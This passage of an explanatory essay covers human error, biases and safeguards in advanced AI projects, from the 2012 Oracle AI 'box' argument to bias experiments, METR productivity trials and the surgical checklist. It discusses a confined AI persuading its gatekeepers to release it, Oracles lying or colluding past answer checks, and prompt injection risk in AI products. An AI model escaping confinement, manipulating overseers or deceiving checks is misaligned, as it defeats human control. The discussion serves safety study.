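# Human error, bias and procedural safeguards in powerful AI projects

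## The 2012 argument about the people who run an AI project

The study of human error in powerful AI projects covers the mistakes people make while building, testing and running advanced AI, and how organisations can catch those mistakes before they do harm. It is part of AI safety, the field that works on keeping AI systems from causing serious damage, and much of its evidence comes from older fields where a mistake can kill, chiefly medicine and nuclear weapons. Two common remedies are procedural safeguards and automated checks. A procedural safeguard is a precisely defined step, such as a checklist, second signature, review or test, that someone must complete before work continues. In an automated check, a machine carries out an oversight step instead of a person.

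Error is more of a worry than malice because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world, as Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*. If a project ever did destroy it, the people behind it would probably be surprised. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited the book in which that chapter appeared. Six years later, he and two Oxford colleagues applied the same concern to the staff of an AI project in the third section of *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed article in *Minds and Machines*.

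The 2012 argument is about an "Oracle AI", a hypothetical system that only answers questions and might be far more intelligent than its makers. Its operators would confine it, give it no physical means of acting, and communicate with it only through text.

That design leaves the operators as the obvious weak point. In a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong grants that a well-designed box could stop an Oracle from escaping physically, but the Oracle could still try to persuade its operators to release it. He cites five role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and other people played gatekeepers, who stood to win ten dollars if they kept him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of them. Five games with ten dollars at stake are weak evidence about trained staff with more to lose, but an Oracle might also be more persuasive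 than a human.

Many of the control methods work only if people carry them out the same way every time. Armstrong suggests, for instance, that operators ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time. After the Oracle has answered, they would pick perhaps a thousand answers at random and check every one. If all thousand are right, the rate of false answers is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This figure holds only if the sample is random, so if an operator picks the easy answers to check, or chooses test questions predictably, it means very little, and there will be no sign that anything is wrong.

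### The argument in steps

The reasoning about the staff runs, in outline, like this:

1. People make mistakes, and the people who run an Oracle will make them too.
2. Running it safely takes a sustained patience that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom call "alien to our nature".
3. Precisely defined steps, the routine of a bureaucracy, may make up for some of what people lack.
4. People work around bureaucracies.
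5. Most of the steps may therefore have to run automatically.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom say only that procedures may help and that automation may prove necessary. They reason from general knowledge of how people behave, and offer no measurements of how well procedures work or what automation adds.

The claim about patience is mostly about how long operators must keep up their precautions. Any competent person can follow a tedious precaution once, but the operators of an Oracle that gave good answers for months would have to repeat it every day with no sign that it mattered. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025), a review of the psychological literature, offers some later support. It describes restraint bias, the tendency to overrate one's own self-control, and cites an experiment in which smokers with an inflated view of their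 willpower exposed themselves to more temptation and smoked more. Roy-Stang and Davies conclude that an organisation developing advanced AI should build safeguards into its systems and not count on each person to choose the secure way over the convenient one. Applying the smoking result to engineers is their own inference, and they report finding no remedy for the bias itself.

A workaround is any way of getting the work done while skipping a required step or doing it in name only. The argument works only for procedures that people follow often enough to make them useful but work around often enough to justify bringing in machines. It doesn't establish that procedures meet both conditions, and how often people work around a procedure presumably depends on the trade, the rule and the workload.

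### Slips and conceptual errors

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also claim that the greatest errors will be conceptual. These are mistakes in a plan, or in the argument that the plan is safe, rather than slips in carrying out a sound plan, such as a wrong setting or a skipped step. Carrying out a plan correctly does not fix a conceptual error.

Two accidents show the difference. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones. The plan was fine, but somebody carried it out wrongly. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model of the reactions left out lithium-7's contribution. The error was in the design, so the explosion would have been just as large if every technician had followed instructions perfectly. Fallout reached some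 of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

Both examples appear in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, an essay on safety arguments about events that are very unlikely and very bad (this is the same Sandberg). A safety report, they point out, cannot give the probability of a catastrophe. It can give only the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own reasoning is right. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

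P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk as the report states it, weighted by the chance that the argument holds. The second is the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, weighted by the chance that it is wrong. Suppose a report puts the risk at 1 in a million, the chance of a flaw in its argument is 1 in 1,000, and the risk of catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 100:

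P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

The total risk is about 11 in a million, eleven times the stated figure, and roughly ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the argument is wrong. Further work on the stated risk would achieve little, since making it a thousand times smaller would lower the total only from 11 to 10 in a million.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of biomedical papers to check whether 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. About 6 in 100,000 papers are retracted, but one statistical model suggests that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws must be more common than retractions, since a paper is retracted only if somebody notices the flaw. Ordinary slips add to the chance of error. In hospitals, where a wrong dose can kill, something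 like 1 to 2 per cent of administrations involve a dose error. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, included a calculation of around 30 steps that put an upper limit of 2 in a billion per year of operation on the chance of one feared disaster. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the calculation wrong about 0.3 per cent of the time.

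The collider's safety case contained a conceptual flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the flaw. Their corrected estimate put the risk below 1 in a trillion per year, a tighter bound than the original. As far as anyone can tell, the collider was safe despite the faulty argument.

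The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the risk given that the safety argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit nobody has a good way of estimating. In the example above, changing that one number from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 lowers the total from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million, and the correction nearly disappears. They fairly answer the objection that uncertainty might just as well lower the risk by pointing out that when the stated risk is tiny, almost any value of P(X|not A) will be higher. This shows that the correction raises the estimate, but not by how much.

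The correction matters most when the claimed risk is very small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking at Oxford about a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, mentioned probabilities of less than 1 in 10^40. The first term, the risk if the argument is sound, is then negligible, and the question is how far to trust the reasoning. Similarly, a claim of impossibility, such as "the system cannot get out of the box", sets P(X|A) at zero, so the only remaining risk is the second term, which covers the case where the argument is flawed. If a report puts the risk at 10 per cent, the second term makes little difference.

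A checklist or a second signature catches slips because somebody knew the right answer when they wrote the list, but it is much less effective against flawed arguments. For those, Ord and colleagues recommend repeating the calculations independently, making separate arguments that don't share assumptions, and having a "red" team try to demonstrate the danger while a "blue" team attempts an objective assessment, with several rounds of mutual criticism. In the worked example, a second argument of the same quality, with flaws independent of the first's, would bring the total down to just over 1 in a million. If both arguments rested on one mistaken assumption, the second would add almost nothing. Engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. Ord and colleagues think the methods they recommend could often cut the chance of error by several orders of magnitude,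 but they give no measurements to support this.

### Three biases and a race

If the greatest errors are conceptual, it matters whether the people in charge look for them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom name three biases that would make precautions seem less necessary than they are. Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgements than one's track record justifies. Positive outcome bias is overestimating the chance that things will turn out well. (Elsewhere the phrase can mean a preference for publishing positive results.) Status quo bias is preferring the current state or course because it is the current one.

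In the sum above, an overconfident team would set P(not A), the chance that it has made a mistake, too low. A team with positive outcome bias would underestimate the chance of catastrophe even if it assumed it had made a mistake. Status quo bias would affect the team's decision more than its estimates, by making it inclined to continue a project already under way and to see any new precaution as a disruption.

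Two of the three biases could also push the other way. Ord and colleagues expect the wish for a particular answer to bias an advocate's model of an experiment towards safety and a protester's towards danger. In a laboratory with strict habits, status quo bias would protect those habits. So the claim also needs the premise that people who run an AI project mostly want it to go ahead and have fallen into a routine that is too lax, which is plausible. Psychologists have tested the biases in experiments, but Roy-Stang and Davies still list whether they affect AI specialists in the expected form as a question for future studies.

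Finally, according to the 2012 argument, competition makes all of this worse. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman later built a small mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each of n teams has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

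When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each such win is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε/n to the risk of disaster, because the team would have won one time in n anyway and its machine is now slightly more dangerous. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and the enmity e both equal to 1, two teams settle at half safety and run a 50 per cent risk of disaster, while five teams settle at one fifth and run an 80 per cent risk. With half the enmity, two teams return to full safety.

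In the model, adding rival teams usually increases the risk. But extra teams can lower it when each team knows only its own skill and skill counts for a lot. Better information about the teams' abilities tends to raise the risk.

The model is based on reasoning, without data, and supports a narrower claim than *Thinking inside the box* makes. Its teams make no errors, know exactly what risk they run, and accept it because the race makes it worth taking. The 2012 paper claims that rivalry worsens the errors and biases themselves, so that people under pressure come to believe a precaution is unnecessary. Either mechanism would leave a project with fewer precautions, and either could be relevant to the written safety rules of AI companies, but they call for different remedies. Training or outside review might correct a bias, whereas a team that has calculated correctly will change course only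 if the incentives change.

### Walls, locks and reviewers

If most steps are to run automatically, the kind of machine that runs them matters. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom prefer physical precautions that are "dumber" and more inert. Armstrong explains in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* that a clever enough system might conceivably defeat a very advanced electronic lock, but without limbs it could not kick down a wall. A simple barrier is harder to outwit, and its builders understand what it does.

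Automated checks fall roughly into two types, fixed locks and learned reviewers. A fixed lock is a rule in hardware or software, such as a program that will not start a training run until two named people have signed. A learned reviewer is an AI model that makes judgements, such as one that reads what another AI system is about to do and approves or blocks it. The 2012 preference for inert precautions favours fixed locks, because they don't get bored and can't be persuaded.

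However, a lock covers only what its author foresaw. Armstrong remarks that programmers know many cases of code that did exactly what they wrote and not what they intended. Developers might want a machine-learned reviewer because it can respond to situations that nobody listed in advance, but it can also misjudge them, as people can. The closest proposal in Armstrong's paper is to ask several different Oracles the same question without letting them communicate, so that a lie would succeed only if they all told the same one. The method depends heavily on how different the Oracles really are, and Armstrong considers checks of this general type probably "too uncertain to rely on".

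Relying on automation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the greatest errors are conceptual. Automation guards well against slips and workarounds, but a lock enforces its builders' plan, including any mistakes in it. If Los Alamos had automated every step of Castle Bravo, the lithium-7 would still have reacted. A machine-learned reviewer might in principle notice a hole in a safety argument, but the evidence needed to judge whether any does so reliably did not exist in 2012.

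### What each step requires

The argument rests on general plausibility, so it is useful to state what would have to be true for each part to hold.

| Part of the argument | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| People err | Errors in AI projects are frequent or grave enough to matter even after colleagues have had a chance to correct them. |
| The patience needed is "alien to our nature" | Care declines over long uneventful periods, and training or changes of shift do not restore it. |
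| Precisely defined steps may help | Someone can foresee the dangerous errors well enough to write a step against them, and staff carry out the substance of the step. |
| People work around the steps | Staff skip or hollow out steps even when they understand the stakes, and protection goes with them, not only paperwork. |
| Most steps may need automating | Machines can do the steps, the people who are tempted to skip a step cannot easily switch the machine off, and staff do not relax because a machine is watching. |
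| The greatest errors are conceptual | The worst failures trace back to the plan or the safety argument more than to its execution. |
| Biases make precautions seem less needed | Biases that experimenters find in other tasks also affect specialists who judge their own project, and they lean towards too little caution. |
| Competition makes it worse | Rivals' progress changes what staff believe about safety, or what they are willing to do about it. |

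The condition on automation is probably the hardest to meet in full, because a person still writes the rule, sets the configuration and holds the key. Automating a step moves the risk of a mistake from the operator who would have performed it every day to whoever set up the machine. That person has far fewer chances to make one, but a wrong setting affects every run until someone notices it.

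## Experiments on overconfidence, hopeful forecasts and the pull of the status quo

The 2012 argument assumes that the staff of an AI project will misjudge it in a predictable direction, because people in general do. Psychologists have tested that premise for about fifty years, mostly with questionnaires and mostly on students. A few researchers have tested it on experts at work.

To detect a bias, an experimenter needs something to compare people's judgement with. To test for overconfidence, the experimenter asks people many questions and has them give, for each one, a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the right answer. If someone's confidence matches their knowledge, their ranges will contain the answer about nine times in ten, and an overconfident person's ranges will contain it less often. To test for positive outcome bias, the experimenter compares forecasts with results and checks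 whether the forecasts were too hopeful. Status quo bias has no right answer to check against, so the experimenter gives two groups the same options, tells only one group which option is already in place, and compares their choices.

### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

The most direct test among people who use AI comes from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they completed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, which took about two hours each. Before starting a task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin flip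 then decided whether they could use AI on it.

For a task that would take an hour without AI, the programmers expected on average to need about 46 minutes with AI, a saving of 24 per cent. After the study they believed the tools had cut the time to 48 minutes, a saving of 20 per cent. The task actually took about 71 minutes with AI, 19 per cent longer than without it. The confidence interval for the slowdown is wide, from 2 to 39 per cent, but it excludes any speedup.

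It is not surprising that people misjudged the new tools before using them. Their belief afterwards is harder to explain, because by then they had used the tools for many hours and recorded their own times, yet their estimate had moved by only four points. However, they had never seen the same task done both ways, so they could not tell from any single time that they were slower.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the times they went on to record (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 without), so they knew roughly which tasks would be long, but they overestimated how much AI would help. When the coin flip allowed AI, they did not have to use it, but they did so in about five out of six cases in the screen recordings that Becker and colleagues labelled. Becker and colleagues list this over-optimism among the five likeliest causes of the slowdown, since people who wrongly expect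 a tool to help will keep using it.

The programmers' forecasts were too optimistic, but nothing in the trial shows that wishful thinking was the cause. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and paid them more the closer they came. The economists predicted a saving of 39 per cent and the machine-learning specialists 38, so both groups were further off than the programmers. If hope had driven the forecasts, the economists, who presumably had less at stake in AI, should have been less optimistic. Earlier experiments had reported large speed-ups on artificial tasks, and anyone who knew of them would have expected the same here. The trial does not show overconfidence in the strict sense either, because the programmers gave single figures and not ranges.

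Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown itself. The projects were old and very large (over a million lines of code on average), and the programmers knew them well and slowed down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Someone starting a small new project might have gained a lot from the same tools.

### What the 2026 follow-up changes

The tools also improved. From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer ones, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning programmers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The 47 newcomers took 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out an effect of zero.

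METR believes the true saving is larger, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, especially at the new rate of $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand. Others found it hard to report how long a task had taken because they had worked on something else while an agent ran.

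So the 19 per cent slowdown is probably out of date as a description of AI tools. But in early 2025 skilled people were wrong about whether a tool helped or hindered their own work, and stayed wrong after using it. That finding is the one relevant to the 2012 argument, and the follow-up does not change it. The follow-up also suggests that such a check gets harder to run as belief in the tools grows, because the strongest believers are the least willing to work without them.

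The programmers had some idea where AI tools would help, even if they were wrong about how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the follow-up data and estimated a 6 per cent speed-up overall, but 12 per cent on tasks that the programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

Self-reported speedups have meanwhile grown. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, whereas a time saving of 18 per cent amounts to working about 1.2 times as fast. The survey covered different people and later tools, so the gap between the two figures proves little, but METR also has doubts about the size of the reported gains. Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work, and METR suggests this may be because they had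 the earlier findings in mind.

Counting output does not settle whether AI makes programmers faster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that each line is as good and concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote 47 per cent more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI, but took longer to finish their tasks.

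All these studies are about speed, whereas the 2012 argument is about danger. An engineer who overrates what an AI system can do might trust it too much, but might also take the risk of losing control of it more seriously. The trial shows that experts can misjudge their own experience of an AI tool, which makes it less safe to rely on a team's general sense that things are going well, but it doesn't show that the same people would underestimate a hazard.

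### Keeping whatever is already in place

The classic experiments on status quo bias are in Samuelson and Zeckhauser's *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave 486 students, mostly in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire of invented decisions. Each question had a neutral version, in which all the options were new, and other versions in which one option was already in force and the rest were changes from it. No student saw the same question twice.

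In one question, a national commission had to divide its research budget between making cars safer and making highways safer. The table gives the share of students who chose each split.

| Cars / highways | All options new | Already in force | A change from the current split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 30 | 18% | 52% | 16% |
| 60 / 40 | 21% | 37% | 6% |
| 50 / 50 | 21% | 32% | 24% |
| 30 / 70 | 39% | 54% | 28% |

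The groups were small (28 students saw the neutral version), so the individual percentages are rough. Samuelson and Zeckhauser pooled all the questions and fitted a line to the results. If a share n of people would choose an option when all the options are new, about 0.177 + 0.83n choose it when it is already in force. On this line, an option that half of people would choose when it is new gets 59 per cent when it is in force, and one of four equally attractive options gets 38.5 per cent instead of 25. The increase is largest for options that few people would choose if they were new.

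Another of their questions more closely resembles the situation of a company in the middle of a project. Students played airline managers who had to lease a small or a large fleet for each of two years and could switch between years at no cost. Among those who received a good economic forecast for the first year and a bad one for the second, 57 per cent leased the large fleet in the bad year, compared with 43 per cent of those who received the bad forecast first. The bad forecast was equally bad for both groups, but the students who started with a good year adjusted less. The groups had only 28 and 23 students, so this result is suggestive at best.

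Three decades later, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions in two experiments with 311 and 316 Americans recruited online. They registered their plans in advance, which stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data. They also calculated that the 1988 study had on average only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. The bias nonetheless reappeared in three of the four questions and was strongest in the one about the safety budget. Participants' odds of choosing a given split of that budget were at least about two and a half times as high when it was already in force as when it was a change.

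The question that failed was about the colour of a new car. Xiao and colleagues suggest that changing a colour takes one word to the dealer, whereas people considering a change of job or budget can imagine costs that the question never mentioned. This gives some support to the view that preferring the status quo is often rational. An existing arrangement has at least survived so far, and somebody presumably had reasons for choosing it. However, Samuelson and Zeckhauser explicitly ruled out the costs of changing in some of their questions, and the students still favoured what they had.

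The students protected whichever split they inherited, 70/30 or 30/70, so the bias can preserve a strict routine as well as a lax one. It favours continuing a project mainly where continuing needs no decision. Samuelson and Zeckhauser point out that their questionnaire always named the alternatives, while in ordinary life people may not notice that they have a choice. A training run that continues until somebody stops it is a good example of a choice people may not notice.

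### Judging a decision by its result

This section has so far covered how people judge the future. People who study incidents have the opposite problem, because they already know what happened.

Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician recommends a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, although 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Across all the matched pairs, the successful version scored 0.70 higher. Baron and Hershey had told the students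 the odds, so knowing the outcome gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. In their experiments, the participants they asked agreed that outcomes shouldn't affect the ratings, but outcomes affected those participants' ratings anyway.

Baron and Hershey's sample of twenty students was very small, but the effect has held up. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people and showed the good and bad results to separate groups. Baron and Hershey had shown everyone both, which probably weakened the effect, since many students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in a public register of replications, reports that the new study confirmed both the effect and its direction.

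Baron and Hershey distinguish outcome bias from a sound inference. If an outsider does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision. Someone reading about an accident at an AI company is usually in that position. The inference weakens as the details come out, and once readers know what the staff knew, the result should not affect their judgment of the decision. Baron and Hershey also remark that nobody sets up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turn out well. Any collection of incidents therefore leaves out the equally risky decisions that turned out well, so it can't show how often a given kind of shortcut leads to harm.

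### Why a missed warning looks clearer afterwards

Hindsight bias leads people who know what happened to think it was more likely all along. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the original experiments. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an event such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the chances of four possible endings. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence stating how the war had ended, but each group was given a different ending, so three of the four were false.

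Fischhoff asked students to judge, from a passage alone, how likely a British victory had been. Those who did not know the ending put the chance at 34 per cent, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 per cent. He made 24 such comparisons using four stories, and in every one, students who believed the supposed ending had happened rated it as more likely. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

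The ending also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of a sentence saying that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, those who thought the British had won gave it 5.8, and those who thought the Gurkas had won gave it 4.1. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known.

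That last experiment has a mixed replication record. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect (0.60 standard deviations), and two failures. In one of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect was about a fifth of the size that Chen and colleagues reported. The evidence for hindsight bias in general is much broader than this one design. Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 scholarly papers on it, including work on medical diagnoses, labour disputes and terrorist attacks. Taken together, the evidence supports keeping the idea but not treating 10.8 points as a constant that one could subtract from a judgement.

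Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter, who wrote that after the event "a signal is always crystal clear". Before the event, the same signal is obscure and could mean several things. Suppose a security team receives fifty alarms in a month, all about equally worrying, and one of them precedes a real break-in. Investigators later focus on that alarm, but the team had read all fifty and had good reason to think that any particular one was probably nothing. When investigators find that there was a warning before an incident, they also have to ask how it looked beside the others that arrived with it, who read it, and whether similar warnings had been false alarms.

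Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct what they thought at the time might help. A recent experiment gives some reason for hope. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who knew an event's outcome gave it an average probability of 59 per cent, then lowered this to 49 per cent when asked to judge from the earlier standpoint. The practical equivalent for an organisation is to record its predictions and the reasons for a decision at the time, so that a later inquiry doesn't have to rely on memory alone.

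### Flying with a damaged seal

Outcome bias also affects people who have had good luck, and it is more dangerous then, because a risky decision that ends well looks sound. On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. Engineers had found eroded O-rings after earlier flights. The design did not call for any erosion, but those flights had returned safely, and NASA kept flying.

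The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a departure from a safety rule because nothing bad has followed yet. The software developer Willison (2025) summarises her idea by saying that organisations that get away with relaxing their standards start to build the relaxed standard into their culture. The pattern can then continue without individual bias, because an engineer who joins after the standard has slipped learns the lower standard as normal and may follow it conscientiously.

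How much should a run of successes reassure anyone? Suppose a team skips a precaution twenty times and nothing happens. If skipping it carries a 1 in 50 chance of disaster each time, the team will still get through all twenty unharmed about two times in three:

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

If the shortcut has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each time, the team will get through twenty uses without a failure about 98 times in 100. The clean record is therefore only about one and a half times as likely if the shortcut is fairly safe as if it is very dangerous, so it should shift the team's opinion only slightly. Under the rule Armstrong uses for checking an Oracle's answers, twenty successes in a row show only that the failure rate is below about 14 per cent.

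The Shuttle's record was worse than a clean one because O-rings had eroded on some flights. Erosion meant that part of the protection had failed on a flight that happened to return safely, so it was evidence of danger. A manager who asks only whether the spacecraft came back counts that flight as a success and ignores the evidence.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI companies in an essay that Willison discusses. Some of their products let a language model read text from strangers, who may have hidden instructions in it, and then take consequential actions. Because this usually goes well, he argues, vendors become less careful and come to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. He infers this from what the companies sell and offers no measurements of how their staff think. Some vendors may have calculated the risk and accepted it. The arithmetic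 above would still apply to them, since a short record without attacks would be weak support for their calculation.

### From classrooms to expert teams

Most of the participants in these experiments were students or online workers who spent under half an hour on decisions with no consequences. Sceptics argue that people with real resources at stake will make the effort to be rational. Samuelson and Zeckhauser answer that people don't correct a preference for the status quo as soon as somebody points it out, as they would an arithmetical mistake. In discussions afterwards, their students readily accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they personally had. Real decisions also add pressures that a questionnaire lacks, such as company policy, a public commitment to an earlier choice, or colleagues who favour it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same inertia outside the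 laboratory, in the health plans that Harvard employees chose and in the way university teachers divided their pension savings.

Those decisions were still outside the choosers' professions, and expertise may help with some biases. For example, more senior medical staff have shown less outcome bias than their juniors. This could be because doctors learn over a career to judge a decision separately from its result or, less reassuringly, because confident people are slower to revise a first opinion.

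The METR trial is the best evidence on experts, because it tested skilled people on their own work at professional rates of pay. They were good at judging which tasks would take long, after years of feedback on that, but bad at judging how a new tool affected their speed. This suggests that experience protects people where they get regular, clear feedback. The staff of an advanced AI project get little such feedback on safety, the question that matters most. They learn quickly whether a program runs, but if they skip a safety test and no accident follows, they do not learn whether the test would have found a problem.

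Nearly all these experiments tested individuals working alone, whereas a decision to release an AI model involves several people. Colleagues may correct one another, particularly if somebody has the job of objecting. But if they have all absorbed the same relaxed standard, as Vaughan's account of NASA suggests they might, adding more people won't help much.

No study has measured any of these biases in the people involved in the AI industry's recent accidents. If someone there did not act on a warning, overconfidence may explain it, but so may a deadline, a message that never reached the right person, or a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Telling these apart requires knowing what the person believed at the time and how sure they were, which companies seldom publish.

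## The surgical safety checklist and the gap between ticking and doing

In the 2012 argument, procedure is the first remedy for unreliable staff. Surgery provides the best evidence on how well step-by-step rules work, because surgeons perform a few hundred million operations a year, hospitals count the deaths, and many hospitals now use the same short checklist.

The World Health Organization (WHO) introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a 19-item version, which the surgical team goes through aloud in three pauses.

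| Pause | When | What the team confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Sign in | Before the anaesthetic | The patient's identity and consent, the operation and its site, a mark on the site, allergies, a working pulse oximeter (a clip that measures oxygen in the blood), the risk of breathing problems and of heavy bleeding |
| Time out | Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role, the patient, site and operation again, what the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses are each concerned about, antibiotics within the past hour if the patient needs them, the right scans on display |
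| Sign out | Before the patient leaves the room | The name of the operation as recorded, the count of needles, sponges and instruments, the label on any specimen, faulty equipment, concerns about recovery |

Most of the items guard against slips of memory. Everyone in the room knows that a patient may need antibiotics before the first cut, but each may assume that somebody else has given them. Other items make people share what only one of them knows, such as an anaesthetist's worry about the patient's heart. Surgical teams change from day to day, so the checklist also has everyone introduce themselves, in the hope that a junior nurse who has already spoken once will find it easier to speak again if something looks wrong.

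### Eight hospitals and a whole province

Haynes and colleagues, who had designed the checklist, tested it in eight hospitals in eight countries, from Toronto and Seattle to New Delhi and Ifakara in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards, all within a year. The share of patients who died in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the share who had any major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. The result on deaths is based on roughly 56 cases before and 32 after, and the result on complications on several hundred.

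The researchers also recorded whether staff carried out six steps. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34 to 57 per cent after the checklist was introduced, so even in the trial more than four in ten missed at least one. The share who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 56 to 83 per cent, partly because three hospitals began giving them in the operating room instead of on the ward, where delays were common. At one hospital in a poorer country, that share rose from 30 to 96 per cent, and the share of patients with wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent. This is the clearest sign in the study that a specific step improved patients' outcomes.

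The results at one hospital in a richer country are harder to explain. Staff there performed all six steps for 94 per cent of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, about as much as the average. The introductions and briefings may have made the difference, but Haynes and colleagues couldn't measure how consistently teams held them. Something other than the checklist may also have reduced complications.

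Comparing results before and after cannot settle whether the checklist caused the improvement, because the study had no group of similar hospitals that carried on without it. People also tend to take more care when they know they are being studied (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector was in the operating room, but the hospitals knew about the study either way.

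Health authorities adopted the checklist before it had been better tested. Britain's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks of publication, and the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish, from July 2010, how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) studied the checklist's effect in ordinary use in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. They compared health records from 101 hospitals for the three months before and the three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Complications hardly changed, from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent.

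If the checklist had reduced deaths in Ontario by the same proportion as in the eight hospitals, the rate would have fallen to about 0.38 per cent, and a study of this size would almost certainly have detected that. The data fit anything from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so the checklist may have reduced deaths modestly but could not have halved them.

### A randomised trial in Norway

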